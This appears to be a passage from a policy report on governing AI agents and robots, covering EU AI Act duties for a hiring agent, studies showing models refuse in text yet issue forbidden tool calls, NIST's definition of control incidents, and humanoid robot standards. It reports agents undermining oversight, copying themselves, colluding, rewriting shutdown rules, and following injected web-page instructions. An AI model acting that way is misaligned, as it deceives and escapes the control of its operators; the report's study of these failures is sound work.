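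If the employer becomes the provider, it will need a risk-management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for software it only rents. The 2026 amendments to the Act require the original provider to help, which according to Gardhouse and colleagues includes sharing documentation, explaining known failures and giving access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers should not turn its system into a high-risk one.

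A supplier therefore has two reasons to state clearly that its agent is not for hiring. The exclusion keeps the product out of the high-risk class, and it removes the supplier's duty to help a customer that uses the agent for hiring anyway. That employer could then have the most demanding duties and the least information about the system. An employer could reasonably decide not to use the agent for hiring, and the rules may well be meant to encourage that.

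The high-risk duties for hiring apply only from December 2027, but two other rules matter already. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation among the rules for recruitment agents. It restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement and that significantly affect people. The 290 rejections were probably decisions of this kind.

The AI Act's disclosure duty probably also applies, because an applicant who receives a rejection from the agent may write back to it. The European Commission would not require an AI label if a member of staff had properly reviewed each email and sent it personally. Having the option to review them would not be enough. The duty falls on the agent's provider, which should have built in the label even if it never expected anyone to use the agent for hiring.

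### What the hiring agent must log

Once the high-risk rules apply, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Article 12, the records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after it reaches the market. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, so the provider of a hiring agent has to decide what to log based on those general purposes.

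| Step | Useful record | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager gives the instruction | Exact wording, time and user | The agent's supplier |
| The agent finds and reads the applications | Searches made and files opened | The search tool's supplier |
| The model ranks the applicants | Model version, criteria and ranking | The agent's supplier or the model's provider |
| The agent sends the rejections | Recipients, text and any human approval | The employer or its email supplier |

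An applicant who complained of discrimination would need all four records, because the cause might be the manager's wording, a missing file or the model itself. But if the agent runs on its supplier's computers, the employer may control only the last record. The duty to keep logs "under their control" works better for a single product on a company's own computers than for an agent spread across four suppliers. An employer could get the other records by contract if it asks for them before using the agent.

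The Act requires no logs if the agent is not high-risk, so the supplier's exclusion of hiring can also affect what evidence exists. If the employer successfully argued that the manager's instruction was misuse and did not change the agent's purpose, the agent would remain outside the high-risk class, and the Act would not have required anyone to record how it ranked the applicants.

### Where the legal analyses disagree

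Nannini and colleagues are the most willing to work with the Act as it stands. They argue that its drafters regulated systems by function so that they would not have to redefine AI whenever its design changed. They say a provider should start by listing every external action the agent can take, along with the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. That list would have shown the office agent's supplier that the agent could read applications and contact applicants, however it was marketed. Nannini and colleagues are less certain about how providers will be able to demonstrate compliance. They had to use the Act itself to infer what several of the draft European standards would require, because those drafts were still confidential.

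Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's framework poorly suited to agents. They argue that it assumes a system with clear boundaries when it goes on sale, fairly stable risks, and a clear division of roles between companies. The office agent fits none of these assumptions well, because it gained a tool after the sale, its behaviour may drift, and which company counts as its provider depends on the wording of a brochure. They want policymakers to pay more attention to how agents behave in use and to monitor them more continuously. They also discuss privacy, the unequal distribution of agents' benefits, and regulators' limited staff and expertise, problems that a provider's list of actions would not fix.

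*Mind The Gap* is the most critical of the three. It compares eleven regulatory and policy texts with technical documents from six AI developers and concludes that the legal definitions misdescribe how agents work. It objects in particular to the Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy", arguing that autonomy comes from placing a model in a loop with tools, a structural difference that cannot be measured as a level.

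Nannini and colleagues take the opposite view, and the hiring case supports them. An agent that asks the manager to approve every rejection can run in the same loop as one that asks for no approval, but their levels of autonomy differ, and the difference matters to the applicants. The definition *Mind The Gap* proposes also refers to "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree.

Its stronger argument is that an agent's power depends on its instructions, its software permissions and the barriers around it, and that regulators have paid too little attention to these. Nannini and colleagues largely agree about permissions, but they expect technical standards to deal with them under the Act's general cybersecurity duty. This approach is less tied to a particular technology than a definition built around loops and tools, which could miss an agent with a different design. It also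 leaves the detailed rules to standards bodies, which were aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

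## Agents in voluntary guidance and company safety policies, 2023 to 2026

While the European standards bodies worked on agents' permissions, most practical advice on controlling agents was voluntary. It came from government and university guidance and from AI companies' own safety policies. Much of this material tells organisations to test their systems. Developers had mostly tested what a model wrote, but several experiments in 2026 found that such tests can poorly predict what the same model does when it has tools.

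### Why a test written for text can miss an action

In a typical safety test for a chatbot, an evaluator sends a harmful request and checks whether the model refuses. The reply is the system's only output, so if the model refuses, nothing harmful has happened.

An agent's output can contain both a refusal and a harmful command, and the surrounding software runs the command regardless of the other text. The command may also look harmless. An evaluator can't judge "Open record 4471" without knowing whose record it is and whether the user may see it. Agents usually write their closing message after their tool calls, so an evaluator who reads only that message can miss the harm.

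*Mind The Gap* (2026) by Arnold Cartagena and Ariane Teixeira, a set of experiments separate from the legal analysis of the same title discussed earlier, gives an example. A model replied to a request for pharmaceutical data that it had to follow data protection protocols. At the same time, it called one tool to query clinical data and another to export a document, both with forbidden settings.

### The same requests in chat and with tools

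Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of having tools from the effect of being told to use them. They gave eight open-weight models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public set of test tasks for agents. Each request came in several versions. One was an ordinary chat, and another added instructions typical of an agent but no tools. Two others gave the model the relevant tools, one with an instruction to answer in words and the other with an instruction to carry out the request using the tools.

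The table gives the share of harmful requests that four of the models refused.

| Model | Chat | Agent instructions, no tools | Tools available, told to answer in words | Told to act with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

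The agent instructions alone made little difference to refusal rates. Making the tools available lowered the rates for all eight models, by 6 to 39 percentage points. When the models were told to act, the total drop from the chat version ranged from 15.5 points for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The column for available tools matters most for a risk framework. When the warehouse's technicians connected their assistant to the purchasing software, they did not change the model, but on this evidence they may have changed which requests it would refuse. If so, any tests run before the connection would be out of date.

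With tools, the models needed a stronger internal signal of harm before they refused. Failure to recognise harm does not seem to explain the drop, because Rodríguez and colleagues could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by examining the models' internal activity, whether or not the models had tools.

The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the scoring also changed between versions. Another AI model judged the chat replies, while a program searched the output for the relevant tool calls. The tested models were fairly small, at 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the experimenters switched off extended reasoning where they could.

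Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the same problem in a way that does not depend on how often a model refuses in chat:

transfer failure rate = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ all requests refused in chat

Researchers wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and tested five open-weight models on them. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools and ordinary wording, it made unsafe calls for about 150 of those 289, a transfer failure rate of 52%. The small model Command R 7B had the lowest rate, 10%. It isn't necessarily safer, because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The chat and tool prompts expressed the same intent in different words, so wording may account for some of the difference between chat and tool results.

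Cartagena and Teixeira tested larger commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs across six regulated fields. They gave every model tools and scored its final text and its tool calls separately. They did not compare chat with tool use. The tools were simulated, so no real data was at risk, and a fixed program checked whether each call was forbidden.

Even when the system's instructions stressed safety and privacy, models refused in their text but still attempted a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the harmful runs with those instructions. All six models did this at least once. Nearly half of these runs were in the legal field, where words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" readily led to written refusals.

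Under neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models, but it used no tools in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A buyer who chose a model by its overall score might therefore choose the one that does the least work. The scoring program wrongly flagged 3.8% of legitimate requests as forbidden, which is too few to explain the main results.

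In some runs, the experimenters added software that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted such calls about as often as before, but under neutral instructions, personal data appeared in their answers 6 to 31 percentage points less often. This supports Nannini and colleagues' view that limits on an agent should be enforced outside the model.

A new tool can also affect the text a model writes. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, gave 11 models harmful questions about images. In one condition, the models could use tools to zoom in, read text, label objects or run code on the picture. The experimenters graded only the final written answer. With tools, the failure rate rose for every model, by 5.7 percentage points on average. Newer commercial models were also affected, with the rate rising from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus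 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4. The tool's output hardly mattered. When the experimenters replaced the zoom tool with one that returned the original picture, the average failure rate was 34.2% instead of 34.0%.

These results suggest a small change in how drafters word a duty to test. An organisation can comply with a requirement to "evaluate the model" by running only a chat test. Drafters could close this gap by requiring the organisation to evaluate the system with the tools and permissions it will have in use, and to count what the system does as well as what it writes. This wording names no tool or product, so it would still apply when systems change. The EU's code of practice already contains something similar, but only for the most capable models.

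### What developers publish about their agents

Outsiders can rarely check whether developers run tests of this kind. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. It covered 45 items for each agent, including eight about safety and evaluation. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety items across all agents.

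Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information on outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, which are developers' reports on testing and safeguards. Other developers relied on reports about the underlying model or published nothing. Nine agents had published task performance scores but often had no published safety evaluation.

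Disclosure was worst for agents that automate business processes, with 66% of the safety items left blank, compared with 44% for chat products with tools. Many of these business agents can run without a person once an event such as a new email triggers them.

A blank doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues used only public material and correspondence, and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. But for a customer, an unpublished test is not much more useful than no test. An employer deciding whether to let an office agent email job applicants would usually have had to rely on results for the model alone, and the experiments show that those results may not hold for the agent.

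### US guidance on agents

NIST had a general framework and a profile for generative AI, but neither covered agents in detail. Its first step in 2026 was the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January, which invited comments on how to protect agents from attackers and prevent unwanted behaviour by the agents themselves.

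NIST limited the request to systems whose actions can "affect external state", meaning that they cause persistent changes outside the agent. It excluded ordinary chatbots and systems that only look up documents before answering, unless someone has set them up to act autonomously. Because the scope is based on effects, it covers payments, deleted files and opened valves alike, and NIST asked about machinery and internet-connected devices as well as websites. It also asked how far people can undo an agent's actions.

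The same document's definition of an agent is more specific about technology. It requires at least one generative AI model and software that gives the model tools. A purchasing program that learned by trial and error and contains no generative model would not meet the definition, even if it could place the same orders as an agent that does.

The effects test also fails to cover an agent that can only read files, because reading makes no persistent change outside the agent, even if the files are medical records. Cartagena and Teixeira counted such reads as forbidden calls. A drafter who borrowed NIST's phrase for a binding rule would therefore need to extend the rule to cover access to protected information.

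Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among the replies that agents bring new security threats, and that these threats discourage organisations from adopting agents. Most respondents thought the basic principles of cybersecurity still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to advise on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

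In February, before the comment period closed, NIST launched a wider programme. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three areas of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agents' security and identity. The announcement is mostly about helping people adopt agents with confidence, and it sets no limits on what an agent may do. The work on identity could still matter for risk management, because a bank or a supplier can't apply a spending limit to an agent it can't recognise.

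More detailed advice is due from a separate project on control overlays. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems of every kind. An overlay selects the controls that matter for a particular use and explains how to apply them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, one each for generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents and developers. US agencies have had to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" since September 2026.

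NIST (2026) released an outline in January that listed five volumes in order of publication, with the overview and the volume on predictive AI first and the volume on agents last. It planned to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 20 October 2026, the only overlay draft on the project's page was still the January outline for predictive AI. Starting with the best-understood systems and applying the lessons later makes some sense, but it means that organisations already using agents will wait longest for advice written for them.

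They do not need to wait for all of it. The outline includes least privilege, a control that gives each user or program only the access its work requires. NIST wrote the original control for ordinary information systems, but it also suits the warehouse assistant well. The warehouse can give the assistant an account that can order from approved suppliers but cannot add new ones.

The project's categories also do not match output channels neatly. The volume on predictive AI gives the example of software that forecasts when equipment will fail and automatically creates repair work orders. Those work orders are instructions that staff or other software will follow. A user may therefore need the predictive volume for the forecast and the agent volume for the work order, and NIST intends organisations to combine overlays.

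### Defining an incident by the limits an agent breaks

The most carefully worded US text on agents is a definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance published in October 2026 by NIST (the US standards agency), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency). The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to those that deploy them.

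The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The policies, controls or measures must be limits that the operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the agent's task or keep people in control. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

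This definition applies to any kind of output. In a footnote, the agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, messages to outsiders and movement of "physical actuators", the parts that make a machine move. The definition can cover them all because each operator sets its own limits. The warehouse can set a spending limit when it connects its assistant to the purchasing software, and mark some aisles as closed when it connects a forklift, without the agencies having to revise their text.

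The warehouse shows how the definition would work in practice.

| What the agent does | Control incident? |
|---|---|
| Orders from a supplier outside the approved list, with no instruction to do so | Yes, if the action is significant |
| Emails a competitor, although its task was limited to suppliers | Yes, if the action is significant |
| Drives a forklift into a closed aisle on its own initiative | Yes, if the action is significant |
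| Attempts a payment above its limit, which the bank blocks | Probably a near-miss |
| Follows instructions that an attacker hid on a web page, and pays the attacker | No, because an attacker directed it |
| Exceeds its limit because the buyer told it to | No, because the operator directed it |
| Orders 400 pallets instead of 40, within all its limits | Doubtful |

The agencies deliberately exclude attacks. Under their approach, an agent is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident happens to a computer system or its data. The hidden instructions on the web page would usually fall under cybersecurity, which has its own reporting practices. This separation keeps an agent's own failures visible in the statistics, but investigators may not know at first whether an attacker was involved, so they may not know how to classify the incident.

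The order for 400 pallets is a harder case. The mistake could be expensive, but the agent had permission to order that many. The warehouse could argue that it had an implicit policy against absurd quantities, but whether that succeeds depends on how broadly one reads "implicit", which the definition leaves open.

A more general weakness is that the number of incidents depends on how strict each operator is. If one company limits orders to €1,000 and another sets no limit, the same €5,000 order may be an incident only at the first. A careless operator would then report fewer incidents than a careful one. To compare companies, a regulator would need some minimum limits that applied to everyone, and it would have to write them for particular channels.

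The same guidance defines agents more broadly than the January request did. It describes them as systems that interact with an environment, receive information and carry out actions towards a goal, and adds that they "typically" contain a generative model and software that equips it with tools. The January definition required a generative model, so it excluded the trial-and-error purchasing program, which the new definition would include.

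### Singapore's framework and the Berkeley profile

Singapore published a framework for agents on 22 January 2026, two weeks after NIST's request for comments. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as building on a general AI framework from 2020. Singapore thus kept the general text and added a specific one, as NIST had done for generative AI. The new framework is voluntary and applies to any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

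Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts:

- assess and limit the risks in advance
- make people meaningfully accountable
- put technical controls and processes in place
- enable end users to act responsibly

Three of these could appear in a framework for almost any technology. Limiting risks in advance is more specific to agents, because much of the control has to come before an agent acts, when someone decides which accounts, files and tools it can reach. Computer Weekly reports that the framework also covers unauthorised actions and automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much.

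The framework also puts much of the responsibility on the organisation that deploys the agent. A framework addressed only to developers would not have covered the connection that the warehouse's own technicians made.

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley published its profile for agents in February 2026 as an extension of NIST's framework. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), the risks in the profile include agents that undermine human oversight, copy themselves or collude with one another, and false information that spreads from agent to agent. None of these is a separate category among NIST's twelve risks of generative AI, because most of them arise only when a system can act or when several systems interact.

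PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that the profile describes model-centred approaches as inadequate for agents. Stanford Law School argues that the profile is still model-centred, and that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". The title of the Stanford piece suggests that a shutdown rule gives little protection if the agent can rewrite it.

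This objection is fair for any control that depends on the agent's cooperation, but weaker for controls the agent can't reach. In the experiments by Cartagena and Teixeira, blocking software reduced the leaks even though the models kept attempting forbidden calls. A bank's payment limit works the same way, as long as the agent has no permission to change it. But such limits are less effective against collusion, since several agents could each stay within their own limits and still cause harm together.

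The warehouse's main problem is which permissions to give, so Singapore's framework would probably be of more immediate help. A company that runs hundreds of agents with access to its own computer systems would find Berkeley's list of risks more useful. Both documents are voluntary and leave the organisation to decide which actions need a person's approval.

### Company policies that set duties by capability

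Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since revised these documents.

The policies center on dangerous capabilities. A company describes a capability, such as giving substantial help to a person with little training who wants to make a biological weapon, and tests whether a model has it. If the model has it, or may have it, the company must put certain safeguards in place, such as protections against theft of the model and misuse by users.

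The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework has similar thresholds, called critical capability levels, and includes harmful manipulation and the risk that a model could undermine human control. Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026 but still links its precautions to what AI systems can do.

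Capability thresholds avoid two problems that agents cause for the EU AI Act. They apply regardless of a product's intended purpose, so a developer cannot avoid them by describing its product as an office assistant. They also apply regardless of how much computing power training took, so a small model that could break into well-defended networks would meet a cybersecurity threshold.

Capability thresholds also still work fairly well when a system gains a new output channel. In 2023, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software might have written attack code for a person to run, whereas in 2026 it might run the code itself. A threshold for the ability to carry out cyberattacks covers both cases, although the second is more dangerous. OpenAI applied such categories directly to an agent in its system card for ChatGPT Agent. Staufer and colleagues record that the card covers weapons,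 cybersecurity and autonomy, as well as more ordinary problems such as false statements.

Adding a tool to an unchanged model is a harder case. Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that a good test already gives the model tools. Evaluators try to draw out the most a model can do, often by connecting it to a web browser or letting it run programs. If the model stays below the threshold with these tools, a customer who later adds a browser should not change the result. Testing with tools is better than testing the model alone, but the result holds only for the kinds of tool the evaluators tried. A laboratory can test whether a model uses a payment tool competently, but not what will happen once the model has access to a particular company's bank account.

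A capability is also different from a permission. The warehouse assistant could always have written a valid purchase order, and the technicians' connection gave it permission to send one. If it placed forty orders an hour at €500 each, it could spend €960,000 in a weekend. That could ruin a small firm, but it is far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policies are meant to cover catastrophes, so they exclude such losses and would miss most everyday harms if used as a general framework for agents.

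The safeguards may be more fragile than the thresholds. Suppose a model reaches a threshold and the developer relies mainly on the model to refuse dangerous requests. If the developer tested the refusals in chat, the experiments with tools suggest that the model will stop refusing some of these requests when a customer connects it to other software. The model would still be in the right category, but its safeguards would be weaker than the developer believed. A policy can address this by requiring developers to retest safeguards as well as capabilities whenever a model gets a new kind of tool.

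Whether that happens depends on what triggers a new assessment. Anthropic's May 2025 version required a full assessment when a model's effective computing power, a measure that also counts more efficient methods, had grown fourfold, or when six months of other improvements had built up. A new tool alone would not have triggered one. OpenAI's April 2025 version is closer to what agents need. It covers agentic systems that substantially extend what AI can do, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model if those changes make earlier reports unreliable. Adding payments to OpenAI's own product could count, but OpenAI might not know if a customer connected the same model to a payment service.

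Anthropic's policy since February 2026 also contains a threshold that takes account of permissions. It covers AI systems that organisations rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, because such systems would have opportunities for sabotage. A model with moderate abilities can therefore matter more once it has wider access. This makes the threshold better suited to new output channels than one based on ability alone, though it is still aimed at very serious harm.

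These policies bind only the companies that adopt them, and many agents come from other firms. Staufer and colleagues found that 15 of their 30 agents referred to a company safety framework, while 10 had none. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, run on OpenAI's models. OpenAI decides whether the model has reached a dangerous capability, HubSpot builds the product around it, and HubSpot's customers choose whether an action needs approval. Actions need approval by default, but a customer can set up an agent that starts automatically and acts in the background without approval.

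## Robots and other AI-controlled machines, 2023 to 2026

An AI system that moves a machine can injure someone before anyone has time to react, whereas a company can withhold a permission from a HubSpot agent or cancel an order the agent placed. General AI frameworks usually covered AI-controlled machines, because the OECD's definition has mentioned real environments since 2019 and later definitions did much the same. But these frameworks contain little about how fast a robot may move near people or what should happen when someone presses its stop button. Those requirements are in product-safety laws and technical standards written for particular kinds of machine.

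Many of those drafters assumed a machine would stay in one place or have a driver, do a fixed job, and become harmless once it lost power. The warehouse assistant's forklift has no driver, and a walking humanoid may not fit any of these assumptions.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The EU's 2006 machinery directive set rules for moving machines with a driver, who might ride on the machine, walk beside it or steer it by remote control, but had no provisions for driverless ones. EU lawmakers signed its replacement, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, on 14 June 2023. The new rules apply from 20 January 2027, and manufacturers follow the directive until then.

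The regulation defines machinery as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined together "for a specific application". The definition doesn't mention wheels, legs or AI. A forklift clearly meets it, but a humanoid robot that does whatever its owner asks has no obvious specific application, just as the office agent had no obvious intended purpose. A regulator would be unlikely to exempt the robot for that reason, but the manufacturer must still decide which uses to assess.

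A manufacturer can assess the safety of most machines itself. For the six categories in Part A of Annex I, it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to test products. Four are ordinary equipment, such as lifts for vehicle repairs. The other two cover systems with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", one for components sold separately and the other for systems built into a machine.

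A safety function is one that removes or reduces a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Suppose the warehouse assistant chooses the forklift's route, while a separate laser scanner stops the truck whenever someone steps in front of it. Only the scanner performs a safety function, so the assistant does not need assessment by a notified body. If the supplier replaces the scanner with a camera and a machine-learning model that recognises people, that model may belong in Part A. Even then, notified bodies would assess only the embedded learning system and leave the rest of the machine to its manufacturer, as they agreed in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

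The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and the testing company Intertek (2025) describes considerable debate about the term. It is hard to say whether the term covers a model that learned to recognise people before the sale and does not change afterwards. The regulation's preamble supports both answers. It exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the outside check, which seems to describe such a model. But it justifies the check by characteristics such as dependence on data and opacity, which the model also has.

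The Commission's official guide could settle the question, though it will not be binding. By November 2026, about ten weeks before manufacturers had to comply, the Commission had published four chapters, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

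Several of the safety requirements in Annex III apply to self-evolving control systems even if the AI performs no safety function. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and someone must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the machine must also tell its operators what it is going to do and why.

The supervisor of a driverless machine must be able to see its movements and working area, directly or remotely, but may only stop it, start it or send it to a safe position. The machine must work inside a guarded zone, detect people and obstacles, or both. It handles its own safety functions from moment to moment, and the supervisor deals with exceptions. This suits the forklift far better than the hypothetical neutral clause, which required an employee to read every steering command before it took effect.

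The limit on tasks is harder to apply to a robot that takes spoken instructions. A manufacturer can use software or a fence to restrict where the robot moves. It can also define the task narrowly, such as moving boxes between two shelves, so that the limit has some effect. If it defines the task as "helping around the building", the limit will rule out almost nothing.

The Commission can add categories to Annex I by delegated act, based largely on accident data. According to the *MEG meeting minutes* (2025) of its Machinery Expert Group, member states had to send their first data by 20 July 2025 and must send more every five years, after which the Commission has a year to analyse it. The first batch would therefore include no accidents involving a humanoid robot that went on sale in 2026. The drafters partly allowed for this, because uncertainty about how to assess a new technology can also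 justify listing a machine in Part A if it is seriously dangerous.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Before machinery law moved to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, a learning safety system in a machine would have had to satisfy both machinery law and the AI Act, and the notified bodies for machinery were preparing to check the AI Act's requirements as well. The AI Act still determines whether such a system is high-risk, but its technical requirements no longer apply directly.

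The European Parliament and Council required the Commission to add requirements based on the AI Act to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 19 July 2023 | The Machinery Regulation enters into force, though most of it does not yet apply |
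| 27 July 2026 | The amendments move machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 August 2028 | The new AI requirements in Annex III must apply by this date |

The 18 months between the last two dates are less of a regulatory gap than they seem. Manufacturers must meet the regulation's own requirements for self-evolving systems from January 2027. The AI Act's high-risk duties for products would not have applied before August 2028 anyway, because lawmakers had postponed them. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, points out that whether the new arrangement protects people equally well will depend on what the Commission writes.

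The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation still use the term "safety component" differently. Steering software counts as one under the AI Act but generally not under the Machinery Regulation, which requires a safety component to perform a safety function. An AI component in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component under the AI Act and the machine needs a third-party assessment.

A forklift with a laser scanner and a language model that steers it probably needs no such assessment. If so, the model is not classed as high-risk, and the requirements due in 2028 will not cover it. The manufacturer must still make the whole truck safe, but no outsider has to examine the model. This is defensible if the scanner reliably stops the truck, but harder to defend for a robot that can harm people in other ways than driving into them.

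### Machines that fall when the power goes off

ISO, the international standards body, revised ISO 10218-1, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The standard treats the robot as "an incomplete machine" that someone will build into a larger installation (ISO, 2025). It applies to industrial sites and excludes uses where the public has access. It also does not cover the hazards of mobility when a robot is part of a moving platform.

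A typical robot of this kind is an arm bolted to the floor. If a person gets too close, cutting power to the motors usually makes the arm safe, because brakes then hold the joints in place.

A walking humanoid stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. Cutting the power can cause a fall that is more dangerous than the original reason for the stop, according to the trade article Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. A rough calculation shows how dangerous. If a stiff, uniform body of height L tips over from a standing position, the speed of its top when it reaches the floor is:

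speed = √(3 × g × L)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For a height of 1.7 metres, the head would land at about 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. A real robot would bend at the joints and probably land more slowly, but it could still seriously injure a child.

An emergency stop can make a four-legged robot fall, though the risk is lower than for a two-legged one. Rainbow Robotics warns in *Emergency stop procedures* that the emergency button in its four-legged robot's software cuts power to all motors. The legs do not lock, so the robot can keep moving on slopes and stairs. The company advises against using the emergency stop for routine stops because the robot can lose its balance.

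The Machinery Regulation's requirements on stopping suit such robots unevenly.

| Requirement in Annex III | Arm bolted to the floor | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Come safely to a complete stop, after which the power goes off | Easy to meet | Possible if the robot first sits or lies down |
| Stop the danger as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" | Cut the power | Crouch under control, then cut the power |
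| Create no hazard if the power supply fails | Brakes hold the arm | May need a reserve battery, or joints that lock or fold slowly |
| Be stable enough not to fall over | Bolts are enough | Depends on software and motors that keep working |

The emergency-stop clause works best for a humanoid because it describes an effect. It also lets the stop device trigger "safeguard movements", such as a controlled crouch. The power-failure clause is a more serious obstacle because it covers a robot whose battery dies mid-step. Under the annex's general principles, a manufacturer that cannot fully meet a requirement with current technology must come as close as possible. A humanoid's maker could rely on that, but would have to make the case with little support from existing standards.

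Manufacturers normally use technical standards to work out how to meet such broad requirements, but no existing standard fully covered balancing robots at industrial sites. ISO 10218 leaves out mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites. *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a proposal for a new standard published by the British trade association MTA, cited these gaps as its justification and noted that companies were already using such robots.

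ISO defines the subject of the planned standard, ISO 25785-1, as industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to balance and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels and arms, and the standard's title does not mention humanoids. The drafters named the property that causes the danger, about as generally as Ohm recommended.

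Work on the humanoid robot safety standard ISO 25785-1 began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting. The standard had reached committee draft by June 2026. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. For other settings, ISO has a revised standard on service robots in its final approval phase.

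Physical contact, like balance, makes humanoid robots difficult to keep safe. Wise, an industry expert, explained in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* that mobile warehouse robots stay safe mainly by keeping their distance from people, but a humanoid is useful because it touches things. A rule that a robot must stop whenever someone comes near would prevent a humanoid from handing anyone a box. The two longest chapters of the IEEE Humanoid Study Group's *A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025) cover stability and interaction with people.

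### China's numerical standards for humanoids

Chinese standards bodies have set numerical targets specifically for humanoid robots. The first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027. Five set technical requirements, and the sixth describes a platform for simulated tests. The Beijing Daily report *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives many of the figures.

| What the standards measure | Figure |
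|---|---|
| Speed near people | 0.5 m/s at most, as a recommendation |
| Top walking speed on flat ground without a load | At least 1 m/s |
| Updates on the robot's own posture and joints | At least 200 a second |
| Time to calculate a whole-body movement | 20 milliseconds at most |
| Success in grasping a rigid object with one arm | At least 90% |
| Success in grasping a soft or fragile object | At least 85% |
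| Accuracy in extracting and combining information | At least 95% |

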